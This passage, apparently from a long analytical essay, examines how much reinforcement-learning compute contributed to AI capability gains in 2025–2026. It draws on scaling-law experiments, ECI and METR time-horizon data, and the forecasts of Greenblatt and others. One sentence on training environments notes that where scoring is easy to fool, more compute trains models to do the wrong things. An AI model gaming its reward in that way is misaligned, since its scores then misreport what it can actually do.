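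Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that the levelling-off is expected when the base model and the problem set stay the same. In their experiments, changing either one moved the limit. With 500 training problems instead of 6,000, the best number of attempts stopped rising at 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

### Straight lines from Muse Spark and Qwen

In April 2026, Meta published RL curves for its Muse Spark model, the clearest from a leading laboratory since o3. On the training problems, both pass@1 and pass@16 rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so the model was becoming more reliable and also solving more of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy also rose smoothly on tasks that Meta had kept out of training, so the model was not just memorizing answers.

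That is good evidence that large RL runs can be stable, but weaker evidence about how much scores improve with added compute, because the charts show training steps rather than compute. Meta calls the gains predictable but doesn't describe any test in which it forecast later scores from earlier ones.

Cheng and colleagues ran such a test for *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, published in October 2026. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both a sigmoid and a straight line to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute as at step 200.

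Over the first 200 steps, both laws fitted very well and were often almost indistinguishable. Afterwards, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model also trained on programming levelled off, as the sigmoid predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The two runs used the same base model and shared more than 90% of their training problems, and the early data did not show which one would level off.

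The forecasts were reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute, and for the average across all the tests. They were less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues and Tan and colleagues had fitted their curves to held-back problems from the same collection as the training problems, and scores on such problems are easier to predict. Khatri and colleagues did see a similar difficulty on outside tests, where some of their small-batch runs stopped improving while scores on the held-back problems were still rising.

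### Longer extrapolations in games

Hundredfold extrapolations have worked in a simpler setting. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax.

Researchers at Google DeepMind first tried to predict the average game score, but the predictions were poor. In Craftax, a log-linear law didn't fit even the data they already had. They then switched to Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. They compared every pair of networks on the same set of game levels and counted the one with the higher score as the winner. Elo rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. A line fitted to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP predicted the results at 10¹⁹ FLOP fairly well, but overestimated them in both games by the equivalent of about 11 percentage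 points in win rate.

Whether a trend is steady can therefore depend on the measure. Elo measures how often one network beats another, but not how much of the game either can complete. A forecaster who needs to know whether a model can do a particular job would still have to convert the rating into a more concrete measure.

The overall trend also had an exception in Craftax, where a larger network did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ FLOP, worse at 3 × 10¹⁴ and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the networks stopped fighting enemies, which had also earned rewards, as they learned to enter a dungeon. Reusing capacity from the old skill for the new one would have made the larger network's extra capacity less useful for a while. Because such effects depend on how a game awards points, the researchers doubt that one scaling law holds for every RL environment.

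### From one run to the next model

Each of these laws describes what happens when a developer adds compute but keeps the model and the tasks the same, whereas laboratories change both between releases. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how much the base model matters by training small language models to play chess. They pre-trained the models on human games, trained them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles. Chess required little enough compute that they could try 36 combinations of pre-training and RL.

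Base models that predicted human moves better also scored higher after the same amount of RL. Those trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found the same pattern in a model with 1 billion weights that they pre-trained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text.

The best share of compute to give RL also rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for the chess model with 20 million weights. These budgets are far too small to show what share would suit a leading laboratory, but they suggest that RL should get a larger share as training grows. The runs ended well before the scores flattened, so Shen and colleagues could not estimate a ceiling for most of their models and used a straight line instead.

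A run that levels off is poor evidence that RL as a whole has stopped working. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the standard run had made 95% of its possible gain after about 12,000 GPU-hours, with an asymptote of 61%. But allowing longer attempts raised the asymptote by 3.5 points, and using a larger model raised it by 10 points.

These improvements require more compute. Longer attempts more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint, and a larger base model needs more pre-training. Optimists who extend a straight line across several generations of models also assume that developers will keep finding such improvements, but none of the experiments measures how often they do.

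## How o3, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 and GPT-5 measured up

A company may change the base model, the training problems, the tools and the length of the answers in a single release. The main reasoning models of 2025 are therefore a good test of capability forecasts, but only a rough test of what RL contributed.

The scores also reflect when the models were released. By late 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page ranked the model 71st of 242, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, had risen from 16% in July 2025 to 96%.

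The table compares each model with its predecessor on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using scores from Epoch AI. Most scores are uncertain by one to three points in either direction.

| Model | Predecessor | Predecessor's ECI | New ECI | Gain | Published RL compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 | 5.5% of pre-training chip-hours |
| o3, April 2025 | o1 | 142.7 | 147.1 | 4.4 | 10 times o1 |
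| Grok 4, July 2025 | Grok 3 | 139.1 | 146.9 | 7.8 | About 10 times Grok 3 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 150.0 | 2.9 | None |

### DeepSeek-R1: a large gain for $294,000

R1 allows the cleanest comparison because DeepSeek built it on the same base model as V3 and published what the extra training cost. That training cost about a twentieth as much as the base model and added 6.6 points. The best models without long reasoning were improving by about 6 points a year, so this was roughly a year's progress.

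Nearly all of R1's skill at contest mathematics came from the first round of RL. R1-Zero reached 77.9% on the AIME, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. R1, which went through several more stages of training, scored 79.8%, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Amodei was right that a small amount of spending on RL could bring "huge gains", and right to limit the claim to certain tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 had not improved much on some software engineering tasks. METR's time horizons show the same weakness. They rose only from 18 minutes for V3 to 31 minutes for an updated R1 in May 2025, as a commenter noted under Greenblatt's *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (2025).

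The updated R1 scored 142.0 on the ECI, 2.3 points more than the original. This second improvement was about a third as large as DeepSeek's first.

### o3: the clearest jump

o3 is better evidence about scaling, because its predecessor was already a reasoning model and OpenAI disclosed how much it had increased RL compute. The gains also appeared in very different kinds of test. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *o3* page and its equivalent for GPT-5.

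| Test | o1 | o3 | Grok 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 73% | 84% | 84% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 77% | 82% | 87% | 86% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 8% | 20% | – | 25% |
| METR time horizon | 39 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 50 minutes | 3 hours 23 minutes |

o3's time horizon was three times as long as o1's, and the two releases were only four months apart. Its score on chess puzzles rose from 11% to 37%.

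RL compute may not explain all of o3's improvement over o1. o3 also scored higher on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall, with 49% against o1's 41%. Training on mathematics and code is unlikely to teach a model facts, so the higher score could mean that o3 had a different base model, as Greenblatt suspected. The gap between the models was smaller in ordinary use than the benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reported that outside experts found o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks.

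The o3 that OpenAI released in April also differed from the model it had shown in December. Epoch AI tested the released version on FrontierMath and got about 10%, not the 25% that OpenAI had reported (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). On ARC-AGI-1, an easier set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-2, the December model had scored 76% to 88%, depending on how much compute it used. The released model scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists several reasons for the drop: OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was a different one, offered customers less inference compute, and had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the earlier model's training.

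Brown had forecast, based on the December result, that the trajectory would continue. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports FrontierMath scores of 15.8% for the released o3 and 26.3% for GPT-5, both with access to Python. OpenAI therefore did not release a model at the level it had announced in December until August. Progress continued, but anyone who dated the jump from the announcement would have thought it came several months sooner than it did.

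### Grok 4: the most RL compute, but no clear lead

Grok 4 had the largest disclosed increase in RL compute of the year and the largest gain in the ECI table. But xAI started from further behind, and Grok 4 ended up level with o3, which had come out three months earlier. Part of its 7.8-point gain over Grok 3 probably came simply from adding long reasoning, since xAI's small reasoning model, Grok-3 mini, had already scored 141.0.

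xAI's headline result was on Humanity's Last Exam. Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several copies of the model work on a question in parallel, scored 50.7% on the text-only questions and was the first model to pass 50%. Buntz (2025), in *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields*, calls this a leap from the single-digit scores of earlier models. That is true of o1, but OpenAI's o3 had reached 20% without tools or parallel copies. Grok 4 Heavy had both, so its score is weak evidence of what RL training alone had achieved.

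Grok 4's score of 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2 is more impressive. It is almost twice Claude Opus 4's 8.6%. o3 had scored below 3%, and GPT-5 reached only 10% a month later.

Grok 4 had no such lead in software. METR first measured its time horizon at 109 minutes at 50% reliability, against 94 for o3. At 80% reliability, Grok 4's horizon was 15 minutes and o3's was 20, so Grok 4 failed more often on short tasks.

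Later in 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that evaluators had not found Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, even though xAI had pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model. This broadly matches the ECI, on which Grok 4 scores about three points below GPT-5 and four above Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that xAI had "tried to brute force their way to a result" while its competitors invested in better algorithms.

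Greenblatt gave Grok 4 little weight as evidence against RL. He thought xAI might have used the compute inefficiently, trained on poor problems, or never actually reached pre-training scale. This is plausible, since Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes improve models much more than others with the same compute. But it also means that forecasters could not have predicted how good a model would be from its RL compute alone.

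### GPT-5: roughly on trend

GPT-5 beat o3 on nearly every benchmark, usually by a modest margin. OpenAI reported scores of 94.6% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for o3 on the 2025 AIME, 85.7% and 83.3% on GPQA Diamond, and 74.9% and 69.1% on SWE-bench Verified. On a test of customer service for a telecoms company, GPT-5 scored 97% and o3 scored 58%, but GPT-5 did slightly worse than o3 on the airline version.

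OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also reports that the model did better than o3 while writing 50–80% fewer tokens. Some of the progress therefore came as shorter outputs, which the scores do not measure.

On the ECI, GPT-5 gained 2.9 points in 113 days. Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by about 14 points a year, which works out to 4.3 points over the same period. The difference is within the margin of error.

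It is hard to tell how much of GPT-5's gains came from RL. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, the large model OpenAI released in February, so extra pre-training probably wasn't the cause. The gains more likely came from some mix of RL, better data and better algorithms, but the proportions are unknown.

A commenter on Redwood Research's August essay argued that GPT-5 was a poor test of how fast AI could progress, because OpenAI may have prioritized low running costs over capability. The objection has some force, but forecasts of very fast progress in 2025 were about what companies would achieve that year, and Anthropic, Google and xAI had not released anything far above the trend either.

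*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in April 2025, also forecast higher scores than models achieved. It projected that AI agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, by the middle of the year. GPT-5 fell ten points short on SWE-bench Verified, and the best OSWorld score in early August was about 60%.

### Greenblatt's forecast and his revision

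In early 2025, Greenblatt had given three reasons why a jump might happen. RL compute was still low enough to increase quickly. OpenAI seemed not to have tried hard to apply RL to agentic software engineering, in which a model works through a long task by itself. And some large pre-training runs had failed because of problems that companies might fix.

By July he had partly changed his mind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 were somewhat worse than he would have expected if RL on software tasks brought easy gains. He also now thought that OpenAI had already trained o3 on a good deal of software engineering and that the returns "weren't that big". No company had released a much better model thanks to pre-training.

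GPT-5 was the best test available at the time, because OpenAI was rumoured to have focused it on practical software work. Greenblatt's median forecast was a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes, and he considered anything over 6 hours far above the trend. METR measured about 2 hours 17 minutes. One commenter noted that excluding spurious failures would raise this to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly Greenblatt's median.

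METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) revised the figures using more tasks and new testing software. Because o3's time horizon changed too, the fairest comparison is the ratio of GPT-5's time horizon to o3's.

| | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 relative to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's forecast, July 2025 | 90 minutes | 165 minutes | 1.8 times |
| METR's first measurements | 94 minutes | 138 minutes | 1.5 times |
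| METR's revision, January 2026 | 121 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.8 times |

GPT-5 was a little below his forecast on the first measurement and almost exactly matched it on the second. METR corrected another error in March 2026, and Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 203 minutes, which barely changes the comparison.

His scenario of very fast progress, with an 8-hour time horizon by August, did not happen. METR's first estimate for GPT-5 had a confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, well short of 480 minutes. The revised interval, 117 to 480 minutes, reaches 8 hours only at its upper end. METR's original suite had just 14 tasks of 8 hours or more, too few to measure such a horizon precisely, but it would have shown a jump of that size. In the scenario, models also solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-5 still failed a quarter of it.

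### Faster progress, or a single bump?

Greenblatt calculated that time horizons had doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the long-run average. He had expected a somewhat larger speedup.

He added that the data also fitted a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to a pace closer to the historical rate. The figures then available support this. They show the horizon rising from 94 minutes for o3 in April to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about 204 days, close to the historical 210.

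METR's revised figures make the slowdown look smaller. An increase from 121 to 214 minutes in the same 113 days implies a doubling time of about 137 days, which is close to Greenblatt's estimate for 2025 as a whole. o3 still stands out, because the step from o1 to o3 implies a doubling time of about 74 days on Epoch AI's current figures. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell from two models whether growth slowed after o3, or by how much.

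The revision also shortened METR's estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly because older models such as GPT-4 did worse on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the tasks could therefore shift the estimated doubling time by a month, even if the models stayed the same.

### Longer timelines

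After GPT-5, Greenblatt roughly halved his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development within three years. At the start of 2025 he had put the chance of full automation by the start of 2029 at about 25%, and in August he lowered it to about 15%. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell much less, from about 50% to 45%.

He gave models about a 25% chance of completing tasks that take a person a month, with 80% reliability, by the start of 2028, because that would require time horizons to double every 96 days on average. He expected it to take substantially more than a year to get from there to automating all research engineering, and longer still to automate the rest of AI research.

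Progress at or above the trend made him more confident that fast improvement would continue for several years and less worried that models were near the top of an S-curve. He did not conclude that RL had stopped producing gains, but he thought that it might bring diminishing returns if companies kept applying it to base models of the same quality, and that nobody had scaled it for long enough to rule this out.

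Greenblatt sensibly halved his probability of very fast progress. He had considered it plausible but not certain, so when it didn't happen, he had reason to lower the probability without ruling it out. GPT-5 alone might not have justified so large a cut, but the results from Anthropic and xAI had also been disappointing.

### Would better training tasks have brought a jump?

The optimists who blamed poor training environments had a reasonable point, because if a task's instructions are unclear or its scoring is easy to fool, more compute mostly trains the model to do the wrong things. On this view, companies had scaled up RL compute in 2025 but did not yet have the environments to use it well.

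Developers had room to spend more on training tasks. On one rough estimate, a model might attempt a hard software task 100 to 1,000 times during training, at 10 cents to a dollar per attempt. The compute for that task would cost $10 to $1,000, so a developer could reasonably spend a similar amount on building the task, and could then reuse it for other models.

Greenblatt agreed that better tasks would drive much of the next year's progress, but he counted such improvements as part of the existing trend. A steady trend in AI is the sum of many advances. The people working on an advance may think it is big enough to break the trend, but the trend would have slowed without a supply of such advances.

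He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had clearly broken the trend: training deep neural networks at substantial scale, beginning with the image-recognition model AlexNet in 2012, and scaling up generative pre-training. He thought RL and reasoning models had sped up progress somewhat in 2025, but he did not put them in the same class as those two advances.

Greenblatt argued that if companies had only just started to take task quality seriously, the net gain would still be smaller than it looked, because the extra staff and money would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful. Even if AI models soon started building their own training tasks, he expected the benefit to arrive gradually, because they would first help people build mediocre ones. He also did not expect companies to stop wasting compute on botched training runs, because by the time they had learned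 to train well at one scale, they would be attempting a larger one.

This is a good argument against expecting a jump by default, but it can't rule one out. New methods often take time to work. One commenter, who largely agreed with Greenblatt, recalled that in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, some people took the absence of a popular chatbot as a sign that progress in language models was stalling. Another expected companies to need about two years to do this kind of RL well, which would put the benefit in 2026 or 2027. For 2025, Greenblatt's view held up better, because the promised jump from better tasks had not arrived by the time GPT-5 came out.

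### Programming contests: Altman was close to right

When Altman suggested that an OpenAI model might become the best competitive programmer by the end of 2025, the company's strongest published result was o3's estimated Codeforces rating of 2727. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* notes that this was higher than the 2665 rating of OpenAI's chief scientist.

In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in a world final held by the Japanese contest site AtCoder, behind the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak. In August OpenAI reported a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, where only five human contestants did better. In September its models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) within the five hours allowed, one more than the best university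 team. GPT-5 solved 11 of them, and an unreleased model solved the last.

If the test is a live contest, the ICPC result means Altman's forecast came true more than three months before its deadline. It is less clear that OpenAI had the best programmer in the world, because the ICPC is for students, each team of three shares one computer, and OpenAI did not disclose how much inference compute it used. OpenAI also did not publish a rating higher than every human's. Since Altman said only "maybe", he deserves credit for a good forecast.

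He was also right that first place would not mean a model could do a software engineer's job. GPT-5 matched the best human team on ICPC problems, but the same summer METR found that it succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a person a little over two hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work.

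### The mathematics olympiad: better than expected

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42. Both worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard with systems that needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some problems.

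IMO contestants have to write proofs, which DeepSeek had left out of R1's training, so sceptics had reason to expect RL to struggle there. Earlier that month, xAI had reported only 61.9% for Grok 4 Heavy on the equivalent American contest, and presented it as the best score of any model. A commenter on Greenblatt's July essay said a gold-medal result without a formal language was unexpected, and pointed out that OpenAI had ruled out including the new methods in GPT-5.

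Greenblatt at first doubted that the result meant much for software engineering, where checking the work did not seem to be the main obstacle. Another commenter objected that tasks with poor feedback were likely what held AI back in general, including in everyday programming, so faster progress on them mattered a great deal. Greenblatt conceded much of this but still expected no noticeable jump when the methods reached released models.

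## Whether faster progress lasted, and how much of it came from RL

By August 2025, progress had neither sped up sharply nor levelled off. xAI had probably just brought RL up to the scale of pre-training, at least in chip-hours. The following year was therefore the first chance to see the slowdown that Josh You had thought possible. Ord's argument implied the same slowdown, once another tenfold increase in RL had used up the gains that took relatively little compute.

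### No slowdown on the index

Epoch AI estimates that the scores of record-setting reasoning models have risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, but a single trend line for the whole period could hide a slowdown in the second half. The table splits the period at GPT-5, which came out a month after Grok 4.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Days | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
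| o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025) | 136.6 | 150.0 | 329 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 150.0 | 162.5 | 306 | 14.9 |

A line fitted to all the record-setting models in each period rises 14.0 points a year before GPT-5 and 16.7 after it. Neither calculation shows a slowdown.

You's reasoning implied a drop large enough to notice. Models without long reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year, so reasoning models were gaining about 8 more. If all 8 came from growth in RL compute, they would have shrunk to about 1.6 when that growth slowed from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year. The index would then have risen by 6.4 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, but it rose by 12.5. Ord's one further tenfold increase doesn't explain the rise either. Even if it had brought 4.4 points, the whole difference between o1 and o3, the total rise would have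 been only 9.4. Either the leading companies were able to increase RL compute much further than outsiders expected, or much of the progress had other causes.

Progress seemed to slow in the summer of 2026. No model beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the start of September, by which time the record was almost 3 points below the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), which put the record back on the trend.

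In November, Epoch AI's newsletter put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The trend for that week was 168, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174, so the score was at the top of the expected range. Part of the excess may come from changes in the index, because older models' scores rose too. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 164 in Lee's comparison to 166 in the standings Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, and Astra went from 166 to 169 by November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also lists a switch to a new statistical method on 4 November, a few days before Fable 5.2 came out. Adding Fable 5.2's five-point lead over Astra to Astra's original 166 gives about 171, above the trend but well inside the interval.

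### How solid the acceleration is

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date.

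A curve with enough free parameters can fit almost any past data, so the researchers judged the curves by their predictions. They fitted each curve to the early models, measured its error over the following six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. They also removed models to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on any single model.

On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. In the later ECI data, they started almost 5 points higher.

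A single straight line, with no acceleration, best predicted progress on WeirdML. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't focused their RL on such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

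Several curves that bend upwards predicted nearly as well as the two lines, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The exercise was also a poor test for a slowdown, because several of the curves could only bend upwards and none could combine a speedup in 2024 with a slower pace from 2025. The split at GPT-5 is more direct evidence on whether progress slowed.

The date of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that progress became 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1 was released. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons became 40% faster in October 2024.

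The scores of models without long reasoning give some support to the April date. The record among them rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the GPT-4 Turbo of April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in the nearly 11 months to GPT-4.5, a rate of 11 points a year. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the early stagnation may not be real. But if models without long reasoning were already improving by 11 points a year, reasoning models were adding only about 3 points a year to that, not 8. Losing most of that addition for ten months would have lowered the index by about 2 points, which is within the uncertainty of a single score, so the lack of a slowdown would be little evidence about RL either way.

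### METR's tasks ran out

According to Wiblin's July 2026 summary of the data, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months up to mid-2024 and about every four months after that, which is about an eightfold increase per year.

By then the measure was no longer precise enough to tell the competing forecasts apart. Wiblin described the best models as often completing tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. From GPT-5's 203 minutes in August 2025, Greenblatt's forecast of a doubling every 170 days gives 13 hours by July 2026, and a doubling every four months gives 22 hours. Both are within Wiblin's range, and METR's estimates are unreliable above 16 hours. The old seven-month pace would have given about 10 hours, so the data are weak evidence against a large slowdown.

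Wiblin also thinks METR's task times make the models look too capable compared with staff who know the code. The people METR timed had never seen the code before, and someone who worked with it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time on some tasks. Using those shorter times would lower the curve but wouldn't necessarily change its slope.

Progress on less tidy work is harder to track. On GDPval, OpenAI's set of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. However, those graders were AI models, and OpenAI had first used people. On Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine, typical final balances rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. The designers think a good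 human player could make more than $60,000.

Both results show fast improvement, but neither is measured on the same scale as coding tasks, so nobody can yet tell whether the gap between tidy and messy work is growing or shrinking. Patel and AJ's forecast of faster progress outside coding remains untested for the same reason. The gap was still large in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

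### The change of opinion after Claude Opus 4.5

Opinion about AI changed much more abruptly than these measures did. In October 2025 Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later, after using newer coding agents, he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin attributes the wider change in opinion to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, which many programmers found could complete sizeable projects unsupervised.

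Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, the same as GPT-5 three months earlier and 3 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out the week before. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and a broad index like the ECI can miss a large improvement in one use.

Steady improvement can also produce a sudden change in usefulness. Suppose a project takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that makes a mistake on 2% of steps finishes 36% of these projects, and one that makes a mistake on 0.5% finishes 78%. Somewhere between those error rates, delegating the project becomes quicker than doing it oneself. The numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can often notice and fix their mistakes. Wiblin gives much the same explanation.

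He credits more data, more compute and RL for the change, mainly because he knows of no better explanation. He saw no progress on the obstacles sceptics had named, such as the inability to keep learning on the job. This argument by elimination supports the claim that existing methods kept working more strongly than the claim that RL compute in particular caused the change.

### Claude Mythos: a jump, then the old pace

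In spring 2026 Anthropic published scores for Claude Mythos Preview on its own version of the ECI. Claude models had improved steadily on it for two years, but Mythos made about six months' worth of progress in three months. If that pace had continued, progress would have been twice as fast as before.

Anthropic kept training the model and announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5 about two months later. Over those two months the rate of improvement fell back to its earlier level. On Epoch AI's index, Fable 5 was within a point of the trend when it came out in June.

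Wiblin's preferred explanation is that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos from scratch as a much larger model, rumoured to be about five times the size of the earlier Opus models. If he is right, similar jumps will come every year or two, whenever companies can afford a new largest model, and progress will return to the old trend in between. He rightly notes that two data points two months apart aren't enough to settle the matter.

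### Which forecasters missed, and by how much

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the only group that overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

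Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts for 2025 alone had been much closer. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath. For Cybench, the cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 62% and the actual result was 82%. For OSWorld, the test of operating a computer, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI at first judged this fairly close to the result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%.

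Todd's scoring is strong evidence against forecasts that progress in general would stall. It is weaker evidence about RL, because a forecaster could have been right about the returns on RL compute and still have underestimated revenue or benchmark scores.

### How to separate RL compute from other causes

The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that companies began to use more RL, more inference compute and long chains of thought within the same few months, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Other possible causes became more important later.

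| Possible cause | Evidence that would separate it from RL compute |
|---|---|
| Larger or better pre-training | Scores of different base models after the same RL, or a jump when a company introduces a larger base model |
| More inference compute | Scores of successive models at the same cost or number of tokens per answer |
| Better training tasks and algorithms | Runs with the same base model and RL compute but different tasks or methods |
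| Tool use | The same model's scores with and without tools |
| AI help with research | Faster progress after a company's own staff start using a much better model |

These causes also interact. Shen and colleagues found in their chess experiments that RL improved models more when they had more pre-training. If the same holds for large models, part of the gain comes from the combination of RL and pre-training, so the total can't be correctly divided into a percentage for each.

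### More training on one base model

The ideal experiment would train one base model with two different amounts of RL and change nothing else. Cursor came close with Composer 1.5, which had 20 times as much RL as Composer 1 on the same base. But the ECI includes neither model, so the gain can't be compared with the general trend.

Chinese developers have released several pairs of models that do appear in the index and probably share a base model. DeepSeek has confirmed that it built both versions of R1 on the V3 base. For the other three pairs in the table, the evidence is matching names or sizes.

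| Earlier model | Later model | Days between releases | ECI gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 25 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 128 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, April 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 88 | 5.1 |
| Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 117 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, August 2026 update | 111 | 5.9 |

The world's best models gain about 4 points in 111 days, so a company can match or beat that pace for a few months without a new base model. In the most striking case, DeepSeek's V4-Pro used about three times as much pre-training compute as V3 and scored 2.8 points higher than V3.2. The August update to V4-Pro then added twice as many points.

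All of these gains came after pre-training, but they didn't necessarily come from more RL compute. R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking also wrote much longer answers than their predecessors. A company that trails the leaders can train on the output of stronger models, which the leaders can't do.

DeepSeek's disclosures allow a rough check on whether more RL compute explains its gains. V3.2 scored 6.8 points more than R1. DeepSeek built it on the same base model with extra pre-training, and put its post-training compute at more than 10% of pre-training compute, which is at least 1.8 times what R1 took. If each tenfold increase in RL compute brings 4.4 points, as it did from o1 to o3, 1.8 times as much would bring only about 1 point. Explaining all 6.8 points would take about 35 times R1's RL compute. That is nearly twice the compute of pre-training, which DeepSeek would be very unlikely to describe as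 "more than 10%". Better training methods, better tasks and the extra pre-training therefore probably contributed most of the gain.

RL's contribution is harder to isolate in OpenAI's models because the company hasn't said which base models it used. This includes o1 and o3, the best-documented case of a tenfold increase in RL compute. Greenblatt guessed that o1 came from GPT-4o and o3 from GPT-4.1. On the ECI, GPT-4.1 is 8.5 points ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while o3 is only 4.4 points ahead of o1. If those 8.5 points reflect a better base model, the base could account for all of o3's improvement. But Greenblatt thought the two bases were close in quality, which would suggest that GPT-4.1's lead came from its own post-training. In that case, the change of base could account for almost none of the improvement.

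### Larger pre-training runs

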